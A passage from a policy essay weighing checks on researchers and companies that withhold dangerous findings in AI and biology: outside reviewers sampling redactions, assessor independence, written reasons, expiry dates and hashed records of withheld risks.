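The critics of secrecy have the better argument except on specific new ways to cause an epidemic, where the cautious side is more persuasive because a mistake could kill millions and the detail adds little to general defences. Mentors can teach how researchers estimate risks and why they withhold some findings by using failed plots such as Aum Shinrikyo's attempts with anthrax. Neither side has much data. Nobody has counted the capable people who gave up on the field because of its secrecy, and the attacks that secrecy prevented can't be counted.

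### Comparing the checks

An outside reviewer with full access is the strongest check, because someone other than the company sees what was withheld. The reviewer can examine a random sample instead of reading everything. Suppose a company makes 14 redactions, of which 4 conceal dangerous details and 10 improperly conceal embarrassing ones. A reviewer who examines three at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one improper redaction. If only 2 of the 14 are improper, the chance falls to 40%. Random checks are therefore good at detecting a habit of hiding things but often miss a single important case.

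Reviewers also need to be independent of whoever is withholding the finding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Order 14409 the NSA's director both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, because they have secure buildings and the right skills and do not depend on AI companies for money. But their contracts come from the Department of Defense, to which the NSA belongs, so they would be better placed to find a technical error than to report that the NSA had hidden something embarrassing. Congress's auditors at GAO, who ran the covert tests of chatbots, would be more independent.

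Giving a written reason for each redaction takes much less effort. The government's list of 30 withheld records lets outsiders see, without revealing the framework, that the government is withholding its legal reasoning as well as its security rules. They can then challenge this in court. But reasons tend to become formulas. "Security" could justify any redaction, whereas "a fraudster could use this figure to decide how much money to ask for" can justify only a few. If the full reason would itself help an attacker, the author can give it to the reviewer and publish a shorter one.

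An expiry date prevents findings from staying secret after the reason for withholding them has gone. Release triggers work for authors who intend to publish eventually, but an expiry date also binds those who would rather not, because they have to publish when it arrives or give a new reason for waiting. Expiry dates suit AI well, since a weakness in a hosted model stops mattering once the provider withdraws the model, and a year would be long enough for most such findings. In biology, a way of making a virus more dangerous may work just as well in thirty years, so for findings of that kind the date should prompt a new review rather than automatic release.

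The fourth check is a record of whether each withheld risk appeared anyway. For each finding, the author notes what they withheld, why, and what they expect to happen, then publishes a hash of the note. After a year or two, someone else checks whether attackers used the route and whether another researcher published it. If others published 15 of 20 withheld findings within a year, withholding them gave defenders little extra time.

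If no harm follows, comparing the withheld findings with similar published ones would help show whether the secrecy worked or the danger was exaggerated. This record is the only one of the four checks that could show, over time, how well people who withhold findings judge which ones are dangerous. California's five-year rule will require the largest AI companies to keep the originals that such a study would need.

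A small team that withholds a finding usually needs only a written reason and an expiry date, which take perhaps an hour to prepare. In the Northgate example, the researcher could write: "We have left out one bank's name and a payment limit because a fraudster could use them to choose a target. We will publish both on 1 September unless an outside reviewer agrees that customers would still be at risk." Northgate could argue for a later date, but it would have to convince the reviewer, who should have no stake in Northgate's reputation.
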